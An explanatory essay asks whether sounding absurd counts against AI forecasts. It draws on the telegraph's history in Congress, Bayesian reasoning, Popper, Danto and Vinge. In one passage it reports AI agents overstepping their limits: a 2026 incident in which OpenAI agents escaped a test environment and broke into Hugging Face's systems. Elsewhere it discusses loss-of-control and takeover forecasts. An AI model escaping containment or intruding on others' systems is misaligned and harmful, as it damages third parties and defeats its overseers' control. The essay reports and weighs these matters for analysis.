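# The telegraph, the internet and AI: is it evidence against a forecast that it sounds absurd?

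## The argument and the terms needed to judge it

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) now include claims that machines will take over most of the work that people do, design their own successors and perhaps escape human control. People often object that these forecasts sound like science fiction. A common reply is that the electric telegraph, which from the 1840s carried messages between cities in minutes, and the internet, which links computers around the world, would have sounded just as absurd to anyone who had never seen them, yet both arrived. Each was a transformative technology, meaning one that changes how most people work, trade, communicate or govern, and not just one industry. On this view, the strangeness of a forecast about AI is no reason to doubt it.

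### The objection and the reply

The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote an article in the socialist magazine *Jacobin* defending longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. The article mentioned the risk from AI, which Nathan Robinson, editor of the magazine *Current Affairs*, dismissed as science fiction. A blogger answered him in *Nathan Robinson’s Primary Argument Against AI Risk*, saying that Robinson likes to speak of a "hypothetical computer monster". The blogger thought this a laughable way to reason: "Any predictions about the future are going to sound like science fiction." GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, would have sounded like science fiction when the blogger's parents were children and private individuals could not buy a computer.

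With the telegraph and the internet put beside GPT-3, and the missing steps filled in, the reply runs like this:

1. Many transformative technologies sounded absurd before they arrived.
2. So sounding absurd does not separate true forecasts from false ones.
3. AI is like those technologies in the relevant respects.

Therefore the absurdity of a forecast about AI is no evidence against it.

People who like this argument do not all draw the same conclusion from it. The blogger holds that sounding absurd is no evidence about whether a forecast is true. That would follow if every forecast sounded like science fiction, because a property that all forecasts share cannot help anyone tell good forecasts from bad ones. But many forecasts sound dull, such as the claim that next year's phones will have slightly better cameras.

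A more modest conclusion is that absurdity counts for little against a forecast. The forum post *Current AI harms are also sci-fi* points out that people who prefer to worry about present-day AI harms often dismiss future ones as fiction, though the present-day ones were once fiction too. In a 1958 story, a machine-made drawing wins an art competition, some 64 years before a Midjourney image won a ribbon at the Colorado State Fair. In another story from the same year, the authorities arrest a man for a murder that a computer has predicted. One commenter on the post drew the more modest conclusion, granting that an idea's appearance in science fiction is "some evidence against the idea", and objected only to people who use it to dismiss AI risk altogether.

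The boldest conclusion is that mockery counts in a forecast's favour, since people also laughed at the great inventions. Another forum post, *Many important technologies start out as science fiction before becoming real*, comes close to this conclusion. It argues that people paid to spend years thinking about plausible future technology will often get something right, and it lists space travel (1657), video calls (1889) and nuclear bombs (1914). These examples favour writers who think hard about technology, but they don't show that mockery counts in a forecast's favour. The list also includes only ideas that somebody later built, so readers can't use it to judge how many others were never built.

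It is also somewhat unclear what the objection is. "It sounds like science fiction" can simply mean that a claim is unlike anything people are used to. Treating a claim as improbable for that reason is called the absurdity heuristic, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has written about. The telegraph and the internet are direct evidence only against this version of the objection.

Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, instead makes a claim about where the belief comes from. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk (Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*), he calls extinction by AI "a made-up risk" that is there mainly because films and the entertainment industry have bombarded everyone with it for years, and he puts it on a level with aliens landing tomorrow. If he is right, the number of people who hold the belief is poor evidence for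 it, but a belief with a bad source can still be true. Leo Szilard, the physicist who helped to set off the American atomic bomb project, had read about atomic bombs in H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, and the bombs worked. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares similarly write on their book's website that "we can't learn much from a topic's prevalence in fiction" (If Anyone Builds It, *Isn’t this AI stuff just science fiction?*). On this view, Wells's success can't count as support for AI forecasts like theirs either.

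A commenter under *Current AI harms are also sci-fi* gives the version of the objection that is hardest to answer. The commenter takes the critic to mean that there is no clear sign of the danger, that there is no obvious path to it relying only on well-understood phenomena, and that several other things known only from fiction, such as advanced nanotechnology, would have to become real first. The critic concludes that anyone who finds the danger credible anyway has probably taken fiction for a guide to the future. The commenter points out that a list of inventions that did arrive does little to answer this objection, and that faster-than-light spacecraft, teleportation and antigravity are staples of science fiction but none is close to being built.

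Evidence about AI itself would bear on the forecast, and both sides are now arguing about such evidence. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* treats the episode as a glimpse of what worried researchers have in mind, although it also classes their percentages as science fiction "as of now". Kaplan blames a badly designed test and sees incompetence and negligence where others see a machine running amok. Neither reading depends on how the story would have sounded in 1990.

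Some defenders of AI forecasts cite people who take the idea seriously, rather than history. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an older introduction to the subject, imagines a reader who says that superintelligence (a mind much more intelligent than any human) sounds like science fiction. It answers that Google paid $400 million for the AI company DeepMind, and that DeepMind made an ethics board a condition of the sale. A weakness of this evidence is that the people who make a technology may not be the best judges of it. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists assume they are, and leave outside critics in a "sceptics box".

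### Three kinds of claim inside one forecast

A forecast about a technology usually combines several claims that can fail separately. The feasibility claim is about whether people can build the technology and whether it will work. The adoption claim is about who will use it, how much and how soon. The consequence claim is about what it will do to the economy, politics or human life.

| Kind of claim | Telegraph | AI |
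|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | An electric current can carry a message along a wire from one city to another. | A computer system can do the whole of an AI researcher's job. |
| Adoption | Merchants and newspapers will pay to send their messages by wire. | Most large firms will hand over the bulk of their office work to AI within ten years. |
| Consequence | Nations in constant contact will stop going to war with each other. | People will lose control of systems more capable than themselves. |

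A forecast can be right in one part and wrong in another. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) recounts that Benjamin Franklin watched the prototype hot-air balloons and realised at once that air power would someday transform war, which it did. He also hoped that it might convince sovereigns of "the folly of wars", but it did not do so in the next two centuries. Wells was only partly right even on the feasibility claim. He foresaw an atomic bomb, but his burned fiercely for days instead of exploding all at once.

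This distinction limits what the history can prove. Suppose that people in the 1840s found the telegraph itself incredible. Since it worked, that would be one case of a feasibility claim that sounded absurd and was true, but it would not support a claim the same enthusiast made about the telegraph's consequences. GPT-3 is limited as an example in the same way. It shows that a machine could write fluent prose after all, but Robinson, as the blogger reports him, was objecting to a later step in the argument. He allowed that superintelligence might be a risk if it existed, but saw no reason to think that it would exist. To answer him, the blogger has to use other evidence, namely surveys of AI researchers and the pace of recent progress.

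Critics of AI forecasts also dispute different parts of them. CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, written by a professor, makes two points, and one can accept either and reject the other. The first, about feasibility, is that superintelligence is perhaps some distance away. The second, about consequences, is that even a superintelligent system bent on turning the planet into paperclip factories would need planning permission and would face protesters and lawsuits, because intelligence is not the same as power.

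### Base rates, likelihood ratios and Bayes's rule

The argument is that because many true forecasts sounded absurd, sounding absurd does not separate true forecasts from false ones. This is an inference about probability, and three ideas are enough to check it.

A base rate is the share of cases of some kind that turn out a certain way. For forecasts, it is the share of forecasts of a given kind that come true. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence speaks for a claim: take the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, and divide it by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Bayes's rule combines the two. It is simplest with odds, where a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4:

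posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

In a town where it rains on one day in five, the prior odds of rain are 1 to 4. Suppose there are dark clouds at breakfast on 80% of the days when it later rains and on 20% of the days when it stays dry. The likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 20%, which is 4. Somebody who sees dark clouds at breakfast should multiply the prior odds by 4, which gives even odds, or a 50% chance of rain. Counting days gives the same answer. In 100 days, 16 of the 20 wet days and 16 of the 80 dry days start with dark clouds, so it rains on half of the days that start that way.

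If dark clouds were equally common before wet days and dry days, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and seeing them would not change the odds of rain. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

To apply this to absurdity, suppose that 100 of 1,000 forecasts about new technology came true, a base rate of 10%. Of those 100, 60 had sounded absurd, as had 810 of the 900 that failed. The likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 90%, or two-thirds, so the prior odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 27. A forecast that sounded absurd therefore had about a 7% chance of coming true, compared with about 31% for one that sounded sensible (40 successes against 90 failures). In this example, the argument's first premise is true, because most of the forecasts that came true had sounded absurd, but its second premise is false.

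The result depends on how many of the false forecasts sounded absurd, even if the figure for the true ones stays the same. If 60% of the false forecasts had sounded absurd, the ratio would be exactly 1 and absurdity would not be evidence either way. If only 30% had, the ratio would be 2, and a forecast that people laughed at would have an 18% chance of coming true, nearly double the base rate. Absurdity "counts for little" when the ratio is just below 1. The telegraph and the internet, however many people once found them ridiculous, are evidence only about the top of the fraction, the share of true forecasts that sounded absurd. Estimating the bottom, the share of false forecasts that did, requires failures such as teleportation and antigravity, which so far have not come true.

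Palladium observes that people have widely expected nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming to destroy civilization, and that civilization is still here. This doesn't establish a base rate of zero for technological doom, because anyone who survives to do the counting will find that no forecast of human extinction has come true, whether the danger was large or small. Some of the predicted disasters, such as nuclear war, could also still happen. Palladium itself accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge apart from the trend.

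### The AI forecasts in dispute

In late 2026, the debate is mainly about whether AI will automate AI research, whether it will outperform people at most kinds of work, and whether people will lose control of it. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, raised all three in one social media post, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Informed people disagree about each. Big Technology describes self-improving AI as a research goal at OpenAI and Anthropic and "not an inevitability", and Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that self-improvement would level off, as almost every real process does. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander agrees that progress will eventually flatten but denies that anyone has a good argument for putting the ceiling just below human level. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken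 an evil digital god* argues that today's systems still fail at consistent reasoning and long-term planning.

Estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, or most of it, vary widely. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a group of nine forecasters who in 2023 gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. It also cites a study of 89 experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of prediction) that put the chance of extinction by the end of this century at 0.38%. The first question covers an extra hundred years and does not require that everybody die, but that can hardly explain an eightyfold gap. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whom the newspaper interviewed, suspects that the lower figure is nearer the truth. She also thinks we can learn little about the world from predictions that vary this widely.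 We can at least infer that some of the forecasters are badly wrong, though not which ones.

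## Why a new technology is hard to explain before it exists

Suppose somebody in 1750 tried to explain the internet to a neighbour. The neighbour may not understand, because the explanation uses ideas that nobody has yet, such as a computer program. Or the neighbour may understand but not believe it. A neighbour who both understands and believes it will still ask what people will use it for, and the forecaster may not know, because the people who eventually build it won't know either.

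People who reply by citing the telegraph and the internet treat not understanding a claim and not believing it as the same difficulty. But people who call a claim absurd have understood it, or think they have, while someone who lacks the concepts is more likely to be puzzled than to scoff. In a story that John Locke tells, the king of Siam refuses to believe a Dutch ambassador who says that water in Holland sometimes gets hard enough to walk on. The king knew what water and walking were, so he understood the claim but didn't believe it.

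Most people who say that a forecast about AI sounds like science fiction think they understand it, because films and novels have already given them a picture of a machine that turns on its makers. If that picture is wrong, they are rejecting something the forecaster never said, and their misunderstanding can look like disbelief.

### Can anyone predict a discovery?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that part of the future is closed to forecasters altogether. His target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was historicism, his name for the belief that history follows laws from which one can work out its next stages. The outline of his argument, which *Can we predict the future course of history?* takes from the book's preface, is short:

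1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper's argument for the second premise is roughly that predicting a discovery in full requires saying what it is, and anyone who can say what it is and show that it is right has already made it. If a physicist could work out on Monday the theory she would otherwise find on Friday, she would have found it on Monday. A computer that forecasts science has the same problem, because it would also have to forecast its own future results.

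In chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates this difficulty with a conversation in the Stone Age. One speaker predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that he has just invented the wheel by describing it, so nobody is going to invent it later.

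The wheel suits this argument unusually well, because a good description of a wheel is most of what you need to make one. That isn't true of most later inventions. Wells described atomic bombs but did not invent them, because he could not have explained how to build one.

More importantly, both arguments concern describing what a discovery is, and neither rules out predicting what it will do. MacIntyre's speaker could have predicted that one person would someday pull a load that now takes ten, and his friend would have understood him. A merchant in 1750 could have understood the forecast that messages would cross an ocean in minutes without knowing how electricity might carry them. Popper allowed for forecasts of this general kind. He said that his argument applied to historical developments only insofar as the growth of knowledge might influence them, and that it did not rule out predicting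 what would happen under given conditions.

A description of what a technology will do is easy to understand because it leaves out how the technology works, but a listener would need to know that to check the description. The merchant would have understood a forecast that passengers would travel from London to New York in minutes just as easily. That still hasn't happened, but he couldn't have told from the wording which of the two forecasts to believe.

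We can check some forecasts against known physical laws. No signal travels faster than light, so no message can get from London to New York in under about 18 thousandths of a second, even in a straight line through the Earth. If the law is correct, this limit applies even to devices that nobody has thought of yet. Nature can also show that something is possible. Birds showed that objects heavier than air can fly long before anyone knew how to build an aeroplane.

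Bounds of this kind can be very loose. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gives an example in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay about machines more intelligent than people. At an August 1992 workshop on how to build a thinking machine, participants generally agreed that a mind could exist on something other than living tissue, but they disagreed about how much computing power it would take. Some thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of 1,000 of the human brain, while others suspected the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. Most expected computers to catch up with the brain in ten to forty years.

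Forecasters can also extend a trend in performance without knowing which inventions will keep it going. Vinge did this when he forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware had improved so steadily. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He named several routes to it, including AI and closer links between people and computers, but did not claim to know the design. He also admitted that the hardware trend might level off, in which case such intelligence might never arrive. One can doubt the forecast, but Popper's argument doesn't rule it out, because Vinge could state it without first making the discovery.

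### Descriptions that only become available later

The philosopher Arthur Danto described a further limit in the 1960s by imagining an Ideal Chronicler, who, as *What did Danto show?* explains, knows everything that happens at the moment it happens and writes it all down. Even the Chronicler could not have written in 1618 that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody could know how long the war would last. The Chronicler would have recorded Isaac Newton's birth as just another birth. The philosopher Paul Roth goes further and argues that some of what is true of a time cannot be known then, and some of it cannot even be stated.

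*What did Danto show?* gives two reasons for this. Sometimes the future isn't settled yet, as with the length of the war. In other cases the fact is already there, but people lack the concept they need to see it. In 1831 Charles Darwin spent many hours in a Welsh valley with the geologist Adam Sedgwick, looking for fossils. Neither noticed the scored rocks and moraines a glacier had left around them, though Darwin later thought these were as plain as the remains of a burnt house. Many old astronomical photographs show black holes that nobody at the time could have recognised.

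An unsettled future rules out certainty, but somebody in 1618 could still have said that the war would probably be long. A missing concept is a bigger obstacle, because nobody can put odds on a claim they can't state. Without the concept, people may also overlook existing evidence that a technology is coming.

But the obstacle applies only to some descriptions of an event. *What did Danto show?* quotes the philosopher Louis Mink, who wrote that "every event may be predictable under some description". For instance, we may be able to predict that a famine will make people migrate, but not how many will go, or when, or where. Somebody in 1750 could hardly have predicted email spam under that name, but they could have guessed that if letters ever became almost free to send, swindlers would send a great many of them.

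### Explaining by the nearest familiar thing

People usually make sense of a new technology by borrowing concepts from whatever it most resembles. When Bill Gates described the internet to David Letterman in 1995, for example, Letterman asked whether radio rang a bell. In *What Is It?*, Moreau, Markman and Lehmann (2001) report two experiments on how this borrowing affects people's understanding.

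The product in the study was a digital camera, which none of the 40 people in a preliminary check had ever seen or used. The researchers made two versions of an advertisement for it. In one, they wrote that the product worked like a camera, and in the other, that it worked like a scanner, the machine that copies paper pictures into a computer. Both versions had the same main text, which mentioned capturing colour images at the click of a button and sending them from a computer.

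In the first experiment, 128 students saw both advertisements in random order and had 45 seconds to think about the product each time. To find out what the students took the product to be, the researchers showed them the floor plan of an imaginary electronics shop and asked where they would look for it first. Some students answered after one advertisement and others after both. All of them also looked at three photographs of a flowering tree, which differed only in sharpness, and picked the one that matched the quality they expected from the product.

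The second experiment repeated the procedure with 83 students, but the text now specified what each comparison applied to. Students read that they could take pictures as they would with a camera and process them as they would with a scanner.

| When students chose a department | Looked among cameras, camera advertisement first | Looked among cameras, scanner advertisement first |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, after one advertisement | 74% | 32% |
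| Experiment 1, after both | 59% | 35% |
| Experiment 2, after one advertisement | 66% | 25% |
| Experiment 2, after both | 57% | 31% |

In the first experiment, the students who chose a department after seeing both advertisements all had the same information, but the first comparison still had more influence on their choice. Students who looked for the product among the cameras also expected sharper pictures than those who looked among the computer accessories, with averages of 1.79 and 1.41 on a scale from 1 to 3. Students who expected sharper pictures liked the product more.

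Seeing a second comparison did little to correct the impression left by the first. Some students chose a department after seeing one advertisement, then saw the other before saying what picture quality they expected. Their expectations still correlated with their original choice, at 0.34 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

Among the corresponding students in the second experiment, the correlation was −0.04, which is practically zero. Moreau and colleagues conclude that people can combine two comparisons if somebody tells them which part of each to use. The evidence for this remedy is weaker than the evidence for the problem. Among students who chose a department after seeing both advertisements, their order still made a difference of 26 percentage points, compared with 24 in the first experiment. The difference was no longer statistically significant, but the sample was also smaller,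 and the researchers say it is hard to draw a conclusion from this result.

The participants were also all students, and they judged a single product from advertisements. *Analogical Learning and Categorical Identity during Market Emergence* examines how consumers in the actual market judged early digital cameras from firms that had come from other industries. It argues that a firm's existing identity affects how easily people make sense of its new product, and so how highly they value it. This finding is related to the experimental results and consistent with them, though the study did not repeat the experiments.

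The same three researchers compared experts with novices in *Entrenched Knowledge Structures and Consumer Response to New Products*. Experts understood products that continued what was already on the market better than novices did, and saw more benefits in them. But they understood products that broke with the market less well than novices and saw fewer benefits, unless they also knew something about the other field the product drew on. A camera expert, for example, might also need to know about computers to see the point of a digital camera. So an expert's sense that a forecast is absurd may deserve a lot of weight when the forecast extends existing technology, and less when it combines fields and the expert knows only one of them.

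This shows that people can form firm expectations about a product from the first comparison they happen to hear, though not that unfamiliar forecasts are true. Someone who first hears that advanced AI is "like the Terminator" and someone who first hears that it is "like a better search engine" may disagree about a forecast before either has looked at any evidence.

### Uses that the makers do not foresee

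Makers also rely on what they know. *The Shaping of New Product Features*, in strategy+business, summarises research by Mary Benner and Mary Tripsas, which found that firms in the early digital camera market drew on their prior experience when they chose features for customers who had never used such a product.

The same uncertainty surrounded the smartphone in the late 1990s. Nobody was sure what to make of a mobile phone with extra functions, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Mastering the 'Name Your Product Category' Game*. Samsung at one point proposed "camera phone", which suggested fun. HTC preferred "PDA phone", which suggested work, after the pocket-sized electronic organiser called a personal digital assistant. Nokia called one of its phones a "gaming deck", and Ericsson proposed "smart phone". These companies could build the device, so its feasibility was hardly in doubt.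 They disagreed about the adoption claim, that is, who would want the device and for what.

An inventor may be sure that a product is important and still fail to explain its use. Dean Kamen said in 2001 that the Segway, his two-wheeled electric scooter, would do for city dwellers what Henry Ford had done for rural America. He conveyed how important he expected the Segway to be, but not what people would use it for. An article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business uses the Segway as an example of a product that consumers could not categorize. The company stopped making the original model in 2020. A product can be very hard to explain and still not change the world, so people's confusion about it isn't a sign that it will be as important as the telegraph.

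This difficulty affects claims about a technology's adoption and consequences much more than claims about whether it will work. Someone who knows how a system works has good grounds for saying it will work, but much weaker grounds for saying what billions of people will do with it. This applies equally to AI researchers who expect enormous benefits and those who expect a catastrophe.

### Vinge's claim that some futures cannot be explained at all

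A patient explanation might overcome the obstacles described so far, at least in part, but Vinge thought the world after the creation of greater-than-human intelligence could not be explained beforehand. He called that event the Singularity, by analogy with the points in mathematics and physics where the usual rules break down. In his 1993 essay he wrote that science fiction writers who tried to imagine what came next felt "an opaque wall across the future". He told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the world afterwards would be "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before the Singularity.

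In an interview that *Wired* published in March 2012, and that a blog reposted as *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge* (2012), Vinge compared explaining the modern world to Mark Twain with explaining it to a goldfish. If a time machine brought Twain to the twenty-first century, Vinge said, he would catch up in a day or two once someone explained it to him, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Past inventions had unexpected consequences, but people could understand them once they happened. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to put people in the goldfish's position. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), published after his death, contains a 2008 conversation in which he had already used the goldfish, without Twain.

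The comparison is awkward for anyone who defends AI forecasts with the telegraph and the internet. Both belong with the Twain case, because an intelligent person from an earlier century could learn about them in an afternoon. Vinge thought the closest precedent for superhuman intelligence was the rise of humans among the animals. If he was right, the telegraph is a poor model for the most extreme AI forecasts. It should be possible to explain those forecasts if the telegraph is a good model for them.

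People may be less helpless than the goldfish. A goldfish has no language, so it can't ask a question or understand even a rough answer. People can at least describe something they don't understand by what it does, such as a system that makes scientific discoveries faster than all living scientists together. They might also change along with the technology. Vinge told Orban that the roboticist Hans Moravec agreed with Vinge's claims but objected to the word "singularity", because the transition would seem smooth to those who took part in it and became more intelligent themselves. "I intend to ride that curve", Moravec said. Vinge accepted that his own point might then be moot. *We need a better word than "Singularity"* also objects that the path to such a future would be continuous, with no definite point where the old world stops. But it also says that no amount of explanation would have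 shown the beauty of poetry to human ancestors who had no language, which supports Vinge's view.

Even if Vinge was entirely right, the fact that nobody can understand the future doesn't support any particular forecast about it. If people would be equally unable to understand a wonderful future and a terrible one, their inability to understand has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it isn't evidence for either. It therefore can't justify a pessimist's claim that superhuman AI will probably kill everyone or an optimist's claim that there is nothing to worry about.

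Vinge did not stick to the strong version of his claim. In his 1993 essay, he wrote that human extinction was one possibility and might not be the scariest. He also imagined a universe "filled with benevolent gods" if people could somehow build obedience into the machines, although he doubted that rules strict enough to be safe would survive competition. Readers can understand both outcomes, and his reasons for them are ordinary, such as the way people treat animals and the advantage that companies and armies gain from automation. But in 2008 he told Orban that nobody could trace the causes and effects well enough to know what the most dangerous things were. Two years later, in notes for a talk (Vinge 2010, in *The Technological Singularity*), he asked whether people had learned any more about the world after the Singularity, and answered "no".

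The best defence of forecasting in these conditions is an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves, since anyone who could would play just as well, but the beginner can still predict who will win. So it is possible to know roughly how things will end without foreseeing how a more intelligent opponent will act. But the beginner knows the rules and knows that the grandmaster is trying to win. Anyone who forecasts that people will lose control of AI, or that they will keep it, needs comparable evidence about what such systems would try to do and what they would be able to do.

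## What people said about the telegraph before and as it arrived

In 1837 the US Treasury Secretary, Levi Woodbury, asked for proposals for a telegraph, which then meant a chain of towers from which people signalled to one another by sight, as they did in France. Almost everyone who answered wanted to build one of those, according to *What Hath God Wrought*, a history by the Washington public broadcaster WETA. Samuel Morse, a painter who taught at a university in New York, proposed sending electricity along a wire instead. So Congress was already familiar with the idea of fast messages when it had to judge this new way of sending them.

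### Whether it would work

Morse showed his machine to congressmen and President Martin Van Buren in 1838, in the House Commerce Committee's room in the Capitol. The committee's chairman, Francis O. J. Smith, liked it so much that he became Morse's business partner. According to the Library of Congress' *Invention of the Telegraph*, their March 1838 agreement gave Smith a quarter of the shares, so he already had a stake in the venture when his committee reported on telegraphs that April. His enthusiasm is therefore weak evidence of what a disinterested congressman thought. The committee proposed spending $30,000 on a trial, but the country was in a depression and Congress did not act.

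In October 1842 Morse laid about two miles of insulated wire under New York harbour and invited the public to watch. He had exchanged only a few signals when sailors pulled up the wire with their anchor and cut it. The crowd took the demonstration for a hoax and jeered, as his son recounts in *Samuel F. B. Morse, His Letters and Journals* (Morse, 1914). That December he strung wires between two committee rooms in the Capitol and successfully sent messages between them.

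Charles Ferris, a congressman from New York, made the case for Morse's system in *Electro-Magnetic Telegraphs*, a report for the Commerce Committee dated 30 December 1842. He started from two known facts. An electric current flows along a wire that joins the two ends of a battery, and it can produce visible effects at any point on the way. A piece of soft iron with the wire wound around it is a magnet only while the current flows. An operator in one city can therefore open and close the circuit to make a magnet in another city work a device that marks a moving strip of paper. Members had watched this happen from one end of the Capitol to the other, and Ferris wrote that "science makes it certain" that it would happen at any distance. He added that Charles Wheatstone and his partners were already running an electric telegraph over two or three hundred miles in Britain.

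Morse himself explained a serious scientific objection in a letter attached to the report. In his early experiments with a single battery cell, the magnet weakened rapidly as the wire got longer. If that continued, a long line would need an impossibly large battery. In the summer of 1842 he and a colleague, James Fisher, tested this with a battery of 50 small cells, adding wire two miles at a time up to 33 miles and measuring how much weight the magnet could hold. The weight fell over the first ten miles and then showed no further visible drop. Morse concluded that a very small battery would work at any distance. The wire was too short to establish that, since even the trial line to Baltimore would be longer, but the result removed his main reason for expecting failure.

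Ferris also attached a letter from Joseph Henry, a Princeton physicist and an authority on electromagnets. Henry warned Morse that many people would associate the telegraph with the "chimerical projects" that inventors kept bringing before the public, especially recent schemes to drive machinery with electricity. He thought those schemes were premature because their promoters didn't understand the science, whereas science was "fully ripe" for the telegraph. The two proposals might have sounded equally wild to a layman, but Henry judged each by whether the discoveries it needed had been made. He applied the same test to earlier telegraphs, which people had suggested since Benjamin Franklin's day, and said every attempt was bound to fail until electromagnetism was discovered.

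### The mesmerism amendment

The House took up the bill on 21 February 1843. Cave Johnson, a Democrat from Tennessee, said he did not wish to see the science of mesmerism neglected, and proposed giving half the money to a Mr Fisk for experiments in it. Mesmerists put people into trances and claimed to heal them with an invisible fluid called animal magnetism. George Houston of Alabama wanted to include Millerism as well. Millerites believed the preacher William Miller's prediction, based on the Bible, that Christ would return in about 1843.

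Edward Stanly of North Carolina said he would support the mesmeric experiments if Johnson were the subject, and Johnson agreed on condition that Stanly performed them. When another member objected that the amendment was not serious, the chairman ruled that only a scientific analysis could determine how closely the magnetism of mesmerism resembled that of the telegraph. The amendment failed, with 22 members voting for it. WETA says that the 22 wanted to study Millerism, but the text the clerk read out mentions only mesmerism. WETA also says that somebody suggested a telegraph to the moon.

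The joke depended on the word "magnetism", which applied to both mesmerism and the telegraph. *Petitioning Congress*, from IAPSOP, an archive of spiritualist and occult periodicals, explains that the telegraph seemed to many members to involve occult forces acting at a distance. A congressman who had heard of magnetism mainly from mesmerists could easily make the misleading comparison between mesmerism and Morse's machine.

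People who tell this story to defend a strange forecast usually leave out that the members ridiculed three things and were wrong about only one. Nobody has ever found Mesmer's fluid, although doctors later took an interest in the trances, and Christ did not return when Miller predicted. Three cases are far too few to give a likelihood ratio, and the jokers picked mesmerism and Millerism precisely because they were absurd. Even so, the debate is a poor example to use to show that ridicule is worthless as a guide.

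The bill passed two days later by 89 votes to 83, according to the Library of Congress, or 89 to 82, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. Seventy members did not vote. Morse wrote that many of those who voted against the bill had reasons unconnected with the invention, so the vote doesn't show that nearly half the House thought the telegraph impossible. Money was probably one of those reasons. The previous August, Congressman W. W. Boardman, who had "much faith" in the plan, had told Morse that the Treasury was bankrupt and a grant had little chance.

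The Senate passed the bill without a division on 3 March, the last day of the session. The law, *An Act to test the practicability of establishing a system*, set aside $30,000 for a trial. A member could vote for the trial without being sure it would succeed.

### What changed people's minds

Many people still doubted Morse after he had the money. *Historic Moments* (Kirk, 1892), by a mail contractor who spent time with him in the Capitol, describes a test over the first five miles of the line. Members of a congressional committee chose a message, "Mr. Brown, of Indiana, is here", and Morse sent it down the wire and back to a recorder at his side. None of the visitors could read the marks on the paper, so they had to take Morse's word for the meaning. One of them whispered that it was "pretty thin". The complaint was reasonable, because a fraud could have staged the same demonstration.

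Kirk also says that most people who had heard of the plan to send news from Baltimore thought it "too absurd to discuss". Defenders of strange forecasts like to quote remarks like this, but Kirk published his 48 years later, when doubters were more interesting to write about than believers. His memory may be unreliable on other points too. He writes that a nervous Post Office official was in charge of the grant, but the House had moved it to the Treasury, and Morse sent his monthly accounts there.

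By 1 May 1844 the wires had reached Annapolis Junction, 22 miles from Washington. The Whig party was choosing its candidates in Baltimore that day. Morse's assistant, Alfred Vail, got the result from passengers on the Washington train and telegraphed it to Washington ahead of them: Henry Clay for president and Theodore Frelinghuysen for vice-president. Kirk remembers the crowd outside saying that anybody could have guessed Clay, "but Frelinghuysen—who the devil is Frelinghuysen?"

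The crowd had noticed that getting Clay right hardly distinguished a working telegraph from a trick, because a cheat would have said Clay too. Frelinghuysen was much stronger evidence, since a cheat would have been very unlikely to name him. When the train came in, its passengers confirmed both names, and Morse wrote that by then his news had been all over Washington for an hour and four minutes.

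Later that month the Democrats, also meeting in Baltimore, nominated Senator Silas Wright for vice-president. Wright was in the Capitol with Morse and refused by telegraph within minutes. The delegates did not believe the message, so they adjourned until the next day and sent a committee to Washington, where Wright repeated his refusal. According to what Morse told his brother, Cave Johnson had come to him by the end of the month and said, "Sir, I give in. It is an astonishing invention."

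The doubters changed their minds within about a month of the line's first real use because other people could check the messages independently.

### The petition about spirits

In April 1854 another group asked Congress to pay for research into an invisible force. Its members were mostly spiritualists, who believed that the dead were communicating with the living, often by rapping on tables and walls. Their petition had about 15,000 signatures according to Senator James Shields, who presented it, and 13,000 according to Nathaniel Tallmadge, a former senator and the first to sign.

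The petition described heavy objects that moved by themselves, lights in dark rooms, unexplained raps and music, and people who fell into deathlike trances or suddenly recovered from incurable diseases. The signers disagreed about whether spirits were responsible, but they all believed the events were real and asked for a scientific commission with enough money to find the cause.

The text never mentions the telegraph, but Charles Partridge and Samuel Brittan, who gathered signatures for it from subscribers to their newspaper, had named the paper *The Spiritual Telegraph*. IAPSOP explains that some spiritualists suspected that Franklin's ghost had given Morse the idea for the telegraph, and that many saw it as a sign that a greater invention was coming, a line between earth and heaven.

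Shields summarised the petition fairly and then made a long comic speech about alchemists and magicians. Senator John Weller of California suggested sending it to the Committee on Foreign Relations, since the country might need diplomatic relations with the spirits and would have to decide whether Americans kept their citizenship after death. Shields said he had thought of the committee for post offices, in case somebody could set up "a spiritual telegraph between the material and the spiritual world". The senators laughed and set the petition aside without sending it to any committee.

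The spiritualist writer Eliab Capron wrote in 1855 that it was useless to expect men in high places to welcome new truths, and that it was up to carpenters and fishermen to investigate them. A supporter of Morse could have said the same in February 1843, since the remark fits any rejected idea, true or false.

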